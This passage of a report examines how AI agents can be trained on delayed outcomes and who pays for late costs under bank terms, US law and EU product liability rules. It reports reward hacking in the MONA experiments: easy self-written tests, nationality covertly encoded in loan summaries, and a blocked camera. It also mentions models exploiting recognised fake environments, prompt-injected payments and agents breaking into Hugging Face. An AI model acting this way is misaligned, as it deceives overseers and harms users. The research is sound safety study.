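This is the same kind of bound as the one on the tail of the return. With monthly rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, a year of hindsight leaves an error of up to 2.5 out of a possible 10, and three years leave up to 0.2. As N grows, the judge's choices converge to those of someone who sees the whole future. The proof assumes a discount factor below 1, rewards within fixed limits, and a judge who picks the better option more reliably when its advantage is larger.

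It doesn't show that the simulation is accurate. A simulator that leaves out third-year breakdowns would still train a chatbot to recommend fragile televisions, even though the chatbot would have no incentive to lie about them.

Liang and colleagues tested the method on shopping, restaurant recommendations and course advice, with 10,000 training comparisons for each. A language model took the place of the human judge. They defined true utility as 0 if the shopper bought nothing, −1 if the purchase didn't meet the need, and otherwise the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid. The table shows the shopping results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1. PPO is a training method that keeps generating new replies, while DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons.

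| Training | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Hindsight | 0.41 | +0.18 |
| PPO | Hindsight, simulated by the chatbot's own smaller model | 0.49 | +0.12 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Hindsight | 0.35 | +0.18 |

Two hundred people were then randomly assigned to shop with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B, one trained on immediate feedback and the other trained with hindsight. Immediately afterwards, they rated the two versions almost the same, at 3.74 out of 5 for the immediate-feedback version and 3.69 for the hindsight version. Once buyers learned whether the product met their requirement, the immediate-feedback version's rating fell to 2.65, while the hindsight version's was 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers would return the product, was 64% for the immediate-feedback version and 23% for the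 hindsight version.

This is good evidence about one simple kind of delay, in which the shopper later learns a fact that was already true during the conversation. Liang and colleagues published the work in the 2026 *Findings* of the Association for Computational Linguistics, but the models are small and now old. Liang and colleagues also note that longer chains of events may need more elaborate simulation. Maintaining a program involves such a chain, because it depends on what other people ask for and change.

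For code, a developer can measure some of a patch's later effects directly instead of asking a model to predict them. The training program could apply the next three changes from the project's history to each patch, as the paired benchmarks do, and reward the patches that make those changes easier. This would require several extra runs per patch.

### Charging for what the agent leaves behind

A charge at the end of an episode accounts for later costs without the need to simulate them. SMB Bench, the simulated wholesale business, has such a charge for lost customer orders and stock that is spoiling. Bansal and colleagues include it in the profit they use for training. A similar reward for a coding agent could deduct a number of hours for each old test that fails and each service left running.

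The charge doesn't have to be exact. According to *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026), step-by-step rewards preserve the best behaviour if the actions with the highest total reward are also the ones with the best final outcome. If the totals reverse the order, the agent learns the wrong action, and if they tie, it may choose either. The same reasoning applies to closing charges. The quick patch saved two hours but caused about 9.4 discounted hours of upkeep, so any charge above two hours makes the careful patch the better choice. A charge of three hours would be enough, though it is only about a third of the actual upkeep.

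A crude penalty can also make worse work score higher than better work. For example, if the reward deducts points for every added line, an agent can raise its score by leaving out useful tests.

### Rewarding an agent for keeping options open

An older proposal tries to avoid setting a price for each kind of damage. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from the idea that side effects matter because people may want to do something else in the same place afterwards. Their agent gets an extra reward for being able to complete possible future tasks:

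Extra reward = β × D × Σ F(i) × V(i)

V(i) = expected value of γ^N(i)

N(i) is the number of steps the best plan needs to reach the goal of future task i from the current state. F(i) is the probability of that task, and β sets how much future tasks count compared with the current one. D is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that.

Suppose two future tasks are equally likely. Putting flowers in a vase would take five steps, and reaching a door would take three. With γ = 0.9 and β = 1, the extra reward at the end is (0.59 + 0.73) / 2 = 0.66. If the agent breaks the vase on the way, the first task becomes impossible and the extra reward falls to 0.36. The agent therefore has a reason to walk around the vase, even without an explicit rule about vases.

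This reward can also make an agent meddle. In one test, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a person who will eat it. Some possible future tasks involve the sushi, so the agent takes it off the belt. To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues compare the agent with an imaginary one that follows a baseline, such as doing nothing. If the imaginary agent would need N′(i) steps, the value of the task becomes:

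V(i) = expected value of γ^max(N(i), N′(i))

"Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks" rewards an agent for keeping future tasks possible, but only tasks that would still have been possible if the agent had done nothing. In one example, a person is about to eat sushi from a conveyor belt. The agent gains nothing by saving the sushi, because it would have been gone anyway. The paper proves that this rule removes the incentive to interfere when the environment has no randomness.

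When the baseline starts matters for delayed effects. Suppose an agent opens a door to go out, and the wind will break a vase if the door stays open. If the comparison restarts at every step, the broken vase counts as normal once the door is open, so the agent has no reason to close the door. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare the agent with what would have happened if it had done nothing since the start of the episode.

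They tested the idea in gridworlds, small simulated boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. The table shows the average number of unwanted effects per episode.

| Extra reward | Sushi taken | Vase broken | Box stuck in a corner | Side effects in a two-box puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| For future tasks, without a baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
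| For future tasks, with a baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 |

The exact calculation ran out of memory when the puzzle had three boxes. The neural network could handle that puzzle and reduced side effects from 3 to about 1 per episode.

Krakovna and colleagues left more complex agents to later research. The studies by Liang and colleagues and by Bansal and colleagues do train language models on later outcomes, but with other methods. A language-model agent's environment has far too many possible states to list, so a developer would have to choose a sample of future tasks. For a coding agent, the sample could come from the project's list of planned changes. The reward would then depend on how many of those changes a fixed agent could complete with the patch, compared with how many it could complete without the patch.

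### Continuing old runs in SMB Bench

Bansal and colleagues used SMB Bench both to test existing models and to train an open one. They trained it on four of the six businesses, used the fifth for development and kept the sixth for a final test.

Two simpler methods failed. The first rewarded a model for single decisions about restocking onions. The model's scores rose, but profit over the full 90 days fell, because an order for one product affects delivery fees, spoilage and the cash left for everything else. The second trained a model to imitate 65,235 tool calls from the 44 most profitable runs in the training businesses. In 24 trials, this model took over on day 60. It broke down before the end in 17 of them and never beat the original buyer. The public records did not include the stronger models' private reasoning, so the trained model may have learned their actions without learning how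 to keep track of the business.

The next method restored a stronger model's run on a morning between day 60 and day 85 and had Qwen3.8-27B finish the quarter from there four times. A continuation received a reward of 1 if it made more profit than the original run, and 0 if it made less or crashed. The original and the four continuations shared a history and later chance events, so the differences in profit came from the buyer's decisions.

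Each continuation's weight in training was its reward minus the group's average, divided by that average. If only one of the four won, its weight was (1 − 0.25) / 0.25 = +3 and each of the others had a weight of −1. Groups in which all four won or all four lost had no effect. Training consisted of only four updates and 64 continuations.

A dollar reward worked less well than a win-or-lose reward. A crashed run counted as a loss of about $65,000, so even a poor run scored far better if it finished. On the same starting mornings, the completion rate fell to 69% with the dollar reward, compared with 94% with the win-or-lose reward. The two training recipes also weighted the runs differently, so the dollar reward may not explain the whole gap.

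The researchers then ran the model on the sixth business for 12 quarters before training and 12 after, with the same instructions.

| Measure | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Reversals of customer protection per quarter | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| Quarters losing over $10,000 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 1 of 12 (8%) |
| Recognition of the effects of empty shelves in its reasoning | 84.7% | 85.6% |
| Average profit | −$5,984 | −$4,495 |

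The model already recognised the problem before training, but afterwards it stuck to its response more consistently, a step that stronger models often missed in the benchmark.

The profit gain of $1,489 could be chance, since its standard error is $1,133 and its 95% interval runs from about −$700 to +$3,700. The trained model had only two fewer quarters with heavy losses. On the development business, its apparent advantage of $1,203 came from counting one unfinished quarter by the untrained model as a $25,000 loss. Among finished quarters, the untrained model earned $859 more, which could also be chance. The evidence is therefore stronger for steadier behaviour than for higher profit.

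The trained model protected customers consistently, but it spent $11,868 per quarter on the expensive local purchases that protection triggers when stock runs short. GPT-6 Astra spent $4,190 per quarter on them and made a profit of $1,969 on the same business. About 90% of the trained model's emergency spending happened while suppliers had ordinary offers available on credit. It held less than a day's stock on average, although deliveries took about 1.3 days. In 5 of the 12 quarters it ran so short of cash that protection failed at some point.

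Training may not have caused this, since protection also failed for lack of cash in 6 of the untrained model's 12 quarters. Bansal and colleagues suspect the cause was an instruction telling both versions to limit stock to what they could sell before its price dropped. The training also began no earlier than day 60, so the model got no practice building up stock in the first two months. Bansal and colleagues suggest starting some continuations between days 12 and 59.

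### Keeping the horizon short on purpose

A longer horizon also gives an agent more ways to earn reward through behaviour its designer doesn't want, which researchers call reward hacking. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) are most concerned about multi-step hacks, which require at least two actions, none sufficient alone. For example, an agent that writes tests and then writes code to pass them can start with very easy tests, which look harmless at first but help it earn reward when it writes the code.

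MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Instead of the full return, which includes all later rewards, MONA uses only:

Reward for a step = immediate reward + approval

Approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful an action will be later, made without seeing its results. A high score for the code therefore can't reinforce the earlier decision to write easy tests. For example, a reviewer might give low approval to four copies of an addition function because she expects them to cause work next year.

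Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way has no incentive to influence the states and rewards of later steps, but it still has an incentive to influence the overseer's opinion. They compared the two methods on three tasks.

| Task | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests, then code that passes them | Easy tests, high measured reward, poor results on hidden tests | Lower measured reward, better results on hidden tests |
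| Rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on it | Hid the nationality in the wording and used it | About the best result possible without nationality |
| Push one box into a hole while a camera watches | Blocked the camera and pushed in two | Pushed in one |

The first two tasks used Gemini 1.5 Flash and had only two steps each. In the loan task, the researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision. The ordinarily trained agent never mentioned nationality in its summaries, but when the researchers changed an applicant from Welsh to English, it described the same finances more doubtfully.

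Short-horizon training can reduce performance. An agent can't learn a good long-term strategy from approval if the overseer doesn't see why it is good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo in 2016 that top players first thought was a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. In the box task, when the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do well. MONA also doesn't prevent single-step hacks, such as code that contains the expected answers. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using it for the systems of early 2025, whose misbehaviour they thought people could still detect and correct, but agents have become much more capable since then.

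Follow-up work shows how much MONA's results depend on the approval. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) confirmed from the published data that the ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of box-task runs and the MONA agent in none. Heath then replaced the perfect approval with a small model trained to predict good and bad behaviour. The best version still never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. Heath trained his agents for at most 3,072 steps, against about a million in the original, so they may have learned too little to do the task or to cheat.

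### Forecasts and outcomes

MONA and hindsight training both judge an agent's actions by their later effects. In MONA, an overseer predicts those effects, while in hindsight training the judge first sees a real or simulated outcome. Liang and colleagues object to forecasts because an agent can distort them with false claims. Farquhar and colleagues reply that such claims are a single-step problem, which better oversight could address, while feedback based on outcomes can bring back multi-step hacking.

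They support this with another version of the loan experiment. They had a frozen model make the loan decision from the agent's summary, rather than asking for a forecast, and used the result as approval. The agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, and the frozen model acted on it. Limiting the agent's training to one step didn't prevent this, because the approval already contained the result of the next step.

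Hindsight simulation is safer in the shopping task because the chatbot can't change whether a television has 8K resolution. An agent that edits code, tests and records may be able to change the evidence used to judge it later. The choice between measured outcomes and forecasts therefore depends partly on who controls that evidence. If a client measures crashes on machines the agent can't reach, the outcomes are valuable because they include harms nobody foresaw. If the agent writes the tests or the incident reports, an independent reviewer's forecast may be safer, although it will miss some of those harms.

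A provider could also use outcomes to improve the forecasts. Reviewers could study which old patches caused extra work, then judge new patches before anyone knows how they will turn out. An agent's reward would then not depend directly on the result of its own action. The method would still fail if earlier agents had manipulated the records the reviewers learned from.

### Noise, imitation worlds and retired models

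A model may behave differently in a simulation than in real use. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor says that models sometimes recognise a fake environment and try tricks that earn more reward there. Cursor therefore makes its training environments as similar as possible to users' computers. A developer who simulates later costs can follow a sample of real cases to check whether the agents that do best in the simulation also cause the least work outside it.

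Long-term outcomes are noisy. Suppose a careful patch needs five fewer hours of upkeep over a year than a quick one, but upkeep for similar patches has a standard deviation of 20 hours. A developer would need about 250 patches of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even then, the developer wouldn't know which action within each run mattered, and runs averaged about 64 turns in one coding set-up that Zhang cites.

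Feedback on shorter stretches of work can make training more stable. *Breaking the Long Horizon* (2026) compares rewarding sections of a long text with rewarding only the finished piece. Section rewards scored about 4.3, against 3.3 for a stabilised version of the final reward, and cut training time from 5.6 hours to 4.4. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) found that longer training examples made agents more reliable only up to an intermediate length. Both papers concern the length of the work, so they don't show that short-term feedback captures costs that arise afterwards. Restoring the same starting point several times, as Bansal and colleagues did, reduces the noise without shortening the horizon.

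Some outcomes arrive too late to train the model that caused them. If a provider releases a new model every four months, the results of a patch after two years arrive six releases later. They could still help train the current model. In the SMB Bench experiment, Qwen learned by continuing other models' old runs after imitation had failed, which suggests a way to do this. To apply it to real work, a company would have to keep a restorable copy of the code and its environment from the time of the decision, along with a record of what happened next.

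The old cases also help only if the new model tends to make the same mistakes. If the provider has stopped training agents by the time the verdict arrives, it can't use the verdict in a reward, so whoever bears the cost can only try to recover it from the provider or the deployer.

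## Finding out who pays by default under contracts and law

Someone left with a late cost can recover it only through a contract or a law. Four questions show whether they can, and it saves time to ask them in this order:

1. Which contract covers the agent's work, and whom does it make responsible?
2. Does any law override that contract?
3. Does the law cover this kind of loss?
4. Is the liability window still open?

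A volunteer maintainer usually has no contract with anyone involved, so for her the search starts with the law.

### What providers promise

Under the business terms that OpenAI and Anthropic used in 2025, neither company promised that its model's output would be correct. Each limited its liability to roughly what the customer had paid over twelve months and excluded liability for lost profits. Both agreed to defend customers against claims that the output infringed someone else's intellectual property.

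Suppose a firm pays $24,000 a year for an agent that leaves it with a $300,000 loss. Under a cap equal to twelve months' fees, it could recover at most $24,000, or 8% of the loss, and only if it could show that the provider broke the contract. The cap stays at $24,000 if the twelve months are counted back from the faulty act, but if they are counted back from the claim, a firm that cancelled its subscription more than a year before claiming may have nothing to recover.

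The provider's promise to defend customers covers late costs that arise from third-party claims. If a company discovers after three years that an agent copied its code and brings a claim against the deployer, the provider may have to pay for the deployer's defence. The promise doesn't cover extra maintenance, because that involves no third-party claim.

A deployer may also have promised its client more than the provider promised the deployer. For example, a software firm that gives a twelve-month warranty on agent-written code has to repair the defects even if it can't recover anything from the provider.

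### Banks and their customers' agents

Some people now give personal agents their bank passwords. Banks have detected these agents operating inside accounts, according to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*. In October and November 2026, large US banks responded by blocking outside agents, making customers responsible for them, or both.

*씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026), a Korean news report, describes the changes at six banks. The table adds details from *JPMorgan Chase Restricts External AI Agents From Directly Accessing Customer Bank Accounts* (Faridi, 2026), *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026), and *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (PYMNTS, 2026).

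| Bank | What it did |
|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Announced on 13 October that it would block outside agents from accounts; by mid-November it also blocked them from shopping with card details that customers hand over |
| Bank of America | Limited agents' access until it has rules on who is liable for payments that AI authorises; told customers on 27 October not to share passwords with AI assistants |
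| Citi | Said in October that outside agents may not log in; in November made customers responsible for agents they let in anyway |
| PNC | Changed its terms on 18 November to disclaim responsibility for agents that customers let in |
| Citizens | Emailed customers in the same week to warn that they answer for everything an AI assistant does |
| Wells Fargo | From 24 November, treats an agent's transactions as authorised by the customer, including ones the customer didn't want |

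The banks still let agents read balances through authorised connections, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026), and Bank of America is writing its liability rules with agent developers.

The online agreement that Citi (2026) updated in November shows how much responsibility such terms can put on the customer. If a customer gives an outside agent her login details, Citi "will consider any access and actions taken by the agent as authorized by You". The same applies if the details leak and somebody else uses them. Citi accepts no duty to check whether a transaction matches what the customer told the agent. She is also responsible for the agent's misunderstandings and for actions beyond the authority she gave it, "except as otherwise permitted under applicable law". These terms do not apply to AI tools that Citi itself provides.

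A customer who discovers a bad transfer months later also has to prove what happened. Under Citi's agreement, the bank's records are conclusive about what someone did with her login unless there is substantial evidence against them. JPMorgan Chase's *Digital Services Agreement* (March 2026) has a similar rule for customers' instructions. Customers who use an agent therefore have reason to keep their own copy of what they asked it to do.

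### What US law guarantees a bank customer

A federal rule called Regulation E limits what consumers lose to unauthorised electronic transfers. A customer whose password is stolen loses at most $50 if she tells the bank within two business days of learning of the theft, and at most $500 if she takes longer. If she doesn't report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days after the bank sends the statement that shows it, she can lose the full amount of any transfers made after that deadline that an earlier report would have prevented.

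For example, suppose the bank sends a statement on 1 June that shows a thief's first transfer, and the customer reports it on 1 September. The 60 days ended on 31 July. If the thief took $2,000 before then and $3,000 in August, the customer could lose up to $500 of the $2,000 and all of the $3,000.

These limits protect her only if the transfer was unauthorised. In an example from Backbase's *AI in banking*, a software vendor's guide, someone hands a friend a payment card to buy a sandwich, and the friend buys a Tesla. The bank doesn't have to refund the money. The official interpretation of Regulation E likewise makes a customer fully liable when someone exceeds the authority she gave them, until she tells the bank that this person may no longer make transfers.

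That interpretation mentions family members and co-workers but not AI agents. A court could still reach the same result by treating the agent as a helper or as the customer's own tool. Citi's clause on agent errors therefore probably removes little protection that customers had under the law.

The clause on leaked passwords is more doubtful. A hacker who steals a login from an agent's provider never received authority from the customer. Federal law also voids any agreement in which a consumer waives her rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, the statute behind Regulation E. Citi can argue that the customer chose to hand over the password, but under the official interpretation, a customer's carelessness doesn't raise her liability above the limits.

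Liability is harder to settle when an agent reads a malicious web page and follows hidden instructions to send money to a criminal. The customer gave the agent access, but nobody she authorised wanted the transfer. According to 송, no court or regulator appears to have tested the new clauses. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* cites lawyers who expect the use of agents to lead to litigation.

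A customer who wants to stop an agent should tell the bank as well as the agent's provider, because she remains liable for the agent's transfers until she notifies the bank. Businesses need to take more care with their accounts, since Regulation E covers only consumers.

Contracts also set deadlines. Citibank's *Agreement for Online Funds Transfers* (2024) had these:

| Transfer | Time to report an error | Starting from |
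|---|---|---|
| Wire within the US | 30 days | Notice that the bank has carried out the request |
| Transfer between Citibank accounts in the US | 60 days | The first statement that shows the error |
| Consumer's transfer abroad | 180 days | The date the money should have been available |

In each case the customer had one year to sue. Small wrong payments that an agent sends every month could easily go unnoticed for more than 30 days.

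### The EU's product liability rules

Under EU law, a manufacturer must compensate people harmed by its defective product even if it was not careless, and no contract can remove that right. The European Commission's *Liability for defective products* dates these rules to 1985 and their latest revision, Directive 2024/2853, to 2024. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass matching national laws. The new directive applies to products that reach the market after that date, while the 1985 rules continue to govern older ones.

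A directive does not bind private companies by itself. If a country misses the deadline for implementing it, a claimant there has to rely on existing national law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can. Finding out who pays therefore starts with checking whether the country has passed its implementing law and when that law takes effect.

Software counts as a product under the directive, whether customers install it or use it over the internet. The preamble includes AI systems and treats their providers as manufacturers. Free and open-source software falls outside the rules if people develop or supply it outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes such a program therefore isn't liable under the directive, but a company that builds the volunteer's code into a commercial product can be liable for its defects.

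"Manufacturer" also covers a firm that sells someone else's product under its own name, so a company that puts its brand on an agent can be liable even if another company trained the model. The model's provider may also be liable, as the maker of a defective component. A business that substantially changes an agent outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it to others may be liable too. When the manufacturer is outside the EU, a claimant can claim against the importer or the manufacturer's representative in the EU.

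#### Defects that appear after the sale

A product is defective if it is not as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. If a product keeps learning after it is sold, courts must consider the effects of that learning.

Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software that they still control, from an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A manufacturer that can supply updates counts as having control. Suppose an agent in a home-health app adjusts a patient's medicine doses. If the provider later switches the agent to a new model and the doses become dangerous, the provider can't escape liability by showing that the agent was safe when the patient bought the app.

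The provider can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, including while the provider controlled the product. Member states may remove that defence for some kinds of product.

#### Proving the claim

The patient has to prove the defect, her injury and the link between them. She can't inspect the agent, so the directive makes proof easier. Once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence it holds. If the provider refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the injury.

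A further presumption applies if, even after disclosure, the technology's complexity makes it excessively difficult for her to prove the whole case. She then needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the provider may try to prove the opposite.

#### Which losses count

Only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of harm:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised harm to psychological health
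- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for professional purposes
- the destruction or corruption of data that the person doesn't use for professional purposes

A user who becomes slightly lonelier after months with a chatbot would not qualify, but one who develops doctor-diagnosed depression might. A family can claim the cost of restoring photographs that an agent deletes, but a company can't use these rules if an agent deletes its customer records.

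Purely financial loss does not count either. The patient can recover wages she loses because of her injury, but an investor can't recover money she loses on a bad trade. National contract or negligence law may still cover purely financial losses.

#### How long the right lasts

A claimant has three years to sue from the day she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. Her right to sue also expires ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if the injury stayed hidden too long for her to sue within ten.

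Suppose the dose-adjusting agent went on sale in March 2027 and slowly damaged the patient's kidneys, but the damage first showed in 2038, after the ten-year period had ended in March 2037. Because the injury was latent, she can sue until March 2052, as long as she sues within three years of learning the necessary facts. A substantial modification starts a new period, and according to the directive's preamble, this can include changes from an AI system's continuous learning.

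This liability window is far longer than the hour and a half in which a coding agent earns its reward, or the few months that most tests last. But it covers only hidden personal injury, and few of the late costs researchers have measured so far involve such injury.

### The dispute over a separate AI liability law

In 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had led to an AI system's harmful output. It would not have created a new right to compensation for financial loss, but it would have made such claims easier to win where national law already allowed them. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

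*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the parties that support Commission president Ursula von der Leyen disagreed over that decision in a parliamentary debate in October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba of the Socialists and Democrats called the withdrawal a big mistake and urged the Commission to bring the law back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, said, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." She wants a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI.

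Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member who led Parliament's work on a package that loosened the AI Act, opposed more regulation. She argued that the Act already gives Europe a full set of rules.

The new product liability rules already cover a dangerous AI product in someone's home, so the comparison with a charger is weaker than it seems. The withdrawn law would have mattered more for losses those rules leave out. The AI Act doesn't fill that gap, because it imposes duties and fines but gives injured people no right to damages. A breach of its safety rules can help a claimant prove a defect under the product liability rules, but only if those rules cover her type of loss.

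Some support for liability comes from the industry. Stanciuc writes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Altman did so after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026.

### Duties to keep watching a system

The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime. Deployers will have to monitor the systems in use and tell the provider and the authorities if they find a serious risk. Providers must report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning about them.

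The package that Kokalari worked on delayed the rules for high-risk systems. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed sensitive areas, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

Few of the slow costs of agents will fall under these duties. An agent that decides on consumer loans is high-risk, but one that writes ordinary business software or trades shares usually isn't. A "serious incident" means something like a death, serious damage to health or property, or a breach of fundamental rights. Two extra days of maintenance or a decline in a programmer's skill would not qualify.

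The Act also allows companies to delete evidence long before a claim expires. Deployers of high-risk systems must keep the automatic logs for at least six months, but an injured person may sue ten or even 25 years after the product reached the market. A court cannot order a company to disclose evidence it no longer has. A deployer that may want to recover a loss from its provider should keep the logs, the model's version number and the instructions it gave for as long as it could bring a claim.

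### How US courts treat AI systems

Most US claims about harm from AI rely on older state law, and the best-known rulings so far decided only whether a case could go ahead.

#### Agency

In law, an agent is someone who acts for another person, called the principal, and can bind them. A software agent does not meet this definition. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of US law, treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them. A deployer therefore can't blame its software as if it were a disobedient employee. A California law in force since January 2026 goes further. It bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute that the system caused the harm.

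A Canadian tribunal took a similar view in 2024. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after his trip. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate him.

A software company can be the legal agent of its customers. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a rejected job applicant accused Workday, which sells software for screening applicants, of discrimination. In 2024 a federal court in California let the case proceed because employers had allegedly delegated part of their hiring decisions to the company. The ruling concerned discrimination law, so it may not extend to a provider whose AI agent writes poor code.

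#### Negligence

A claimant has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that this caused a harm the law recognises. Whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm is often central. A firm that tested its agent, saw that the agent left old features broken and deployed it anyway has created evidence against itself. This could discourage firms from testing for late costs. But a firm that runs no tests may also look careless, especially if similar firms run them.

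#### Product liability

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a companion chatbot after her son's suicide. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida let most of her claims proceed. It treated the app as a product for claims about its design rather than about the ideas its characters expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the design was defective.

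Many states also require a manufacturer to warn customers about serious dangers it discovers after the sale. If an AI provider learns that an update has made its agent dangerous, it may therefore have to tell customers, even if the original version was sound. The provider has a stronger defence if the deployer made the agent dangerous, for example by giving it new tools or instructions.

Financial losses are again the hardest to recover. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), ships' turbines broke down, damaging only the turbines. The Supreme Court held that the companies operating the ships could not recover repair costs or lost income through product liability and had to rely on their contracts. The case concerned maritime law, but most states have a similar "economic loss rule".

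### A costly codebase

In the addition-function example, the client had to pay for the two days its maintainer spent on the four copies after the warranty ended. The law probably wouldn't change that. In the US, the economic loss rule would be an obstacle to a negligence claim. The EU's new product liability rules don't apply because the client is a company and its loss is purely financial. The software firm can't shift liability to the agent's provider either, since the provider never promised maintainable code.

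The result would change if the contract had set a standard for the code's structure, such as a limit on duplication. The four copies would then breach the contract from the day of delivery. In the US, a buyer of goods usually has four years from delivery to sue, even if it discovers the problem late, though a contract can shorten this to one year. Courts don't always treat custom software as goods, so writing the deadline into the contract is safer.

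It would also change if the code harmed someone. Suppose the client sells the program to the public and an error deletes users' family photographs. In the EU, those users could claim compensation from the client regardless of who or what wrote the code, because the client sells the program under its own name.

A volunteer maintainer is in a weaker position than the client. The contributor who submitted the agent's patch owes her no warranty, and common open-source licences exclude one. In practice, she can protect herself by refusing the patch, since nobody has to pay her for the upkeep once she accepts it.

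### A late trading loss

Suppose an agent sells a one-year contract for $12,000, and a $300,000 claim on it arrives in the eleventh month. The other party can normally enforce the contract. US laws on electronic transactions let software form a binding contract even if no person reviewed it. Singapore's Court of Appeal reached a similar result in 2020 in *Quoine v B2C2*. A trading program had sold digital currency at about 250 times the market rate, and the exchange reversed the trades. The court held that the exchange broke its contract by reversing the trades.

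If a firm was trading with its own money, it bears the loss. It might recover a small part from its provider, up to the liability cap in their contract, but only if the provider broke a promise, and an unprofitable trade doesn't show that it did.

A consumer who lets her own agent trade through a brokerage account usually bears the loss. Regulation E excludes most transfers made to buy or sell securities, and in any case she gave the agent access. In the EU, the loss is again purely financial.

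If an investment adviser used the agent to manage a client's money, the client bears ordinary losses but can bring a claim if the adviser broke its duties to her. Courts judge the adviser by what it knew or should have known when it took the position. If the adviser ignored or concealed a stress test that showed a possible loss of $288,000, that would be strong evidence against the adviser. In arbitration run by FINRA, which oversees US brokers, a client can't bring a claim more than six years after the events behind it.

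Regulators can recover gradual losses that individual customers would hardly notice. In 2022, three Charles Schwab companies paid $187 million to settle Securities and Exchange Commission charges over an automated investment adviser. The commission found that the companies had not told clients the adviser's cash holdings would reduce clients' returns in most market conditions. The misleading statements dated from 2015 to 2018, and the companies neither admitted nor denied the findings. They had to pay because of poor disclosure, so a company that clearly explained the same cost to its clients might have owed nothing.

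### A lost skill

If a programmer can no longer debug code without an agent, her employer bears the cost while she stays, and she bears it when she looks for another job. A weaker skill is not a medically recognised injury, so the EU's product liability rules don't cover it. She would also struggle to win a negligence claim in the US, because her loss is financial and nobody clearly had a duty to keep her in practice. An employment contract or a collective agreement could create that duty, for example by guaranteeing some working time without the agent.

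The loss can also harm a third party. Suppose a doctor's unaided detection rate falls after the clinic introduces an AI tool, as happened in the Polish study of colonoscopies, and the doctor then misses a growth that becomes cancer. The patient can claim against the doctor or the clinic if a reasonably competent doctor would have found the growth, whatever the reason for the mistake.

To make the tool's provider pay, the patient would have to show that the tool had weakened the doctor's skill and that this caused the doctor to miss her growth. Suppose 40 in every 100 patients have a growth, and the doctor used to find 28 of them but now finds 22. Misses have risen from 12 to 18, so only six of the 18, or one in three, result from the lost skill. A US court normally requires proof that the alleged cause more likely than not led to the harm, so each of the 18 patients would lose on these figures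 alone, although the tool harmed six of them.

The provider would also argue that its tool was not defective, since it worked whenever the doctor switched it on. The cost therefore stays with the patients unless the clinic was at fault. Even a patient with a valid claim recovers nothing if she never learns that the doctor missed a growth, or if the clinic can't pay.

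## Making the deployer put money aside: holdbacks, bonds, clawbacks and insurance

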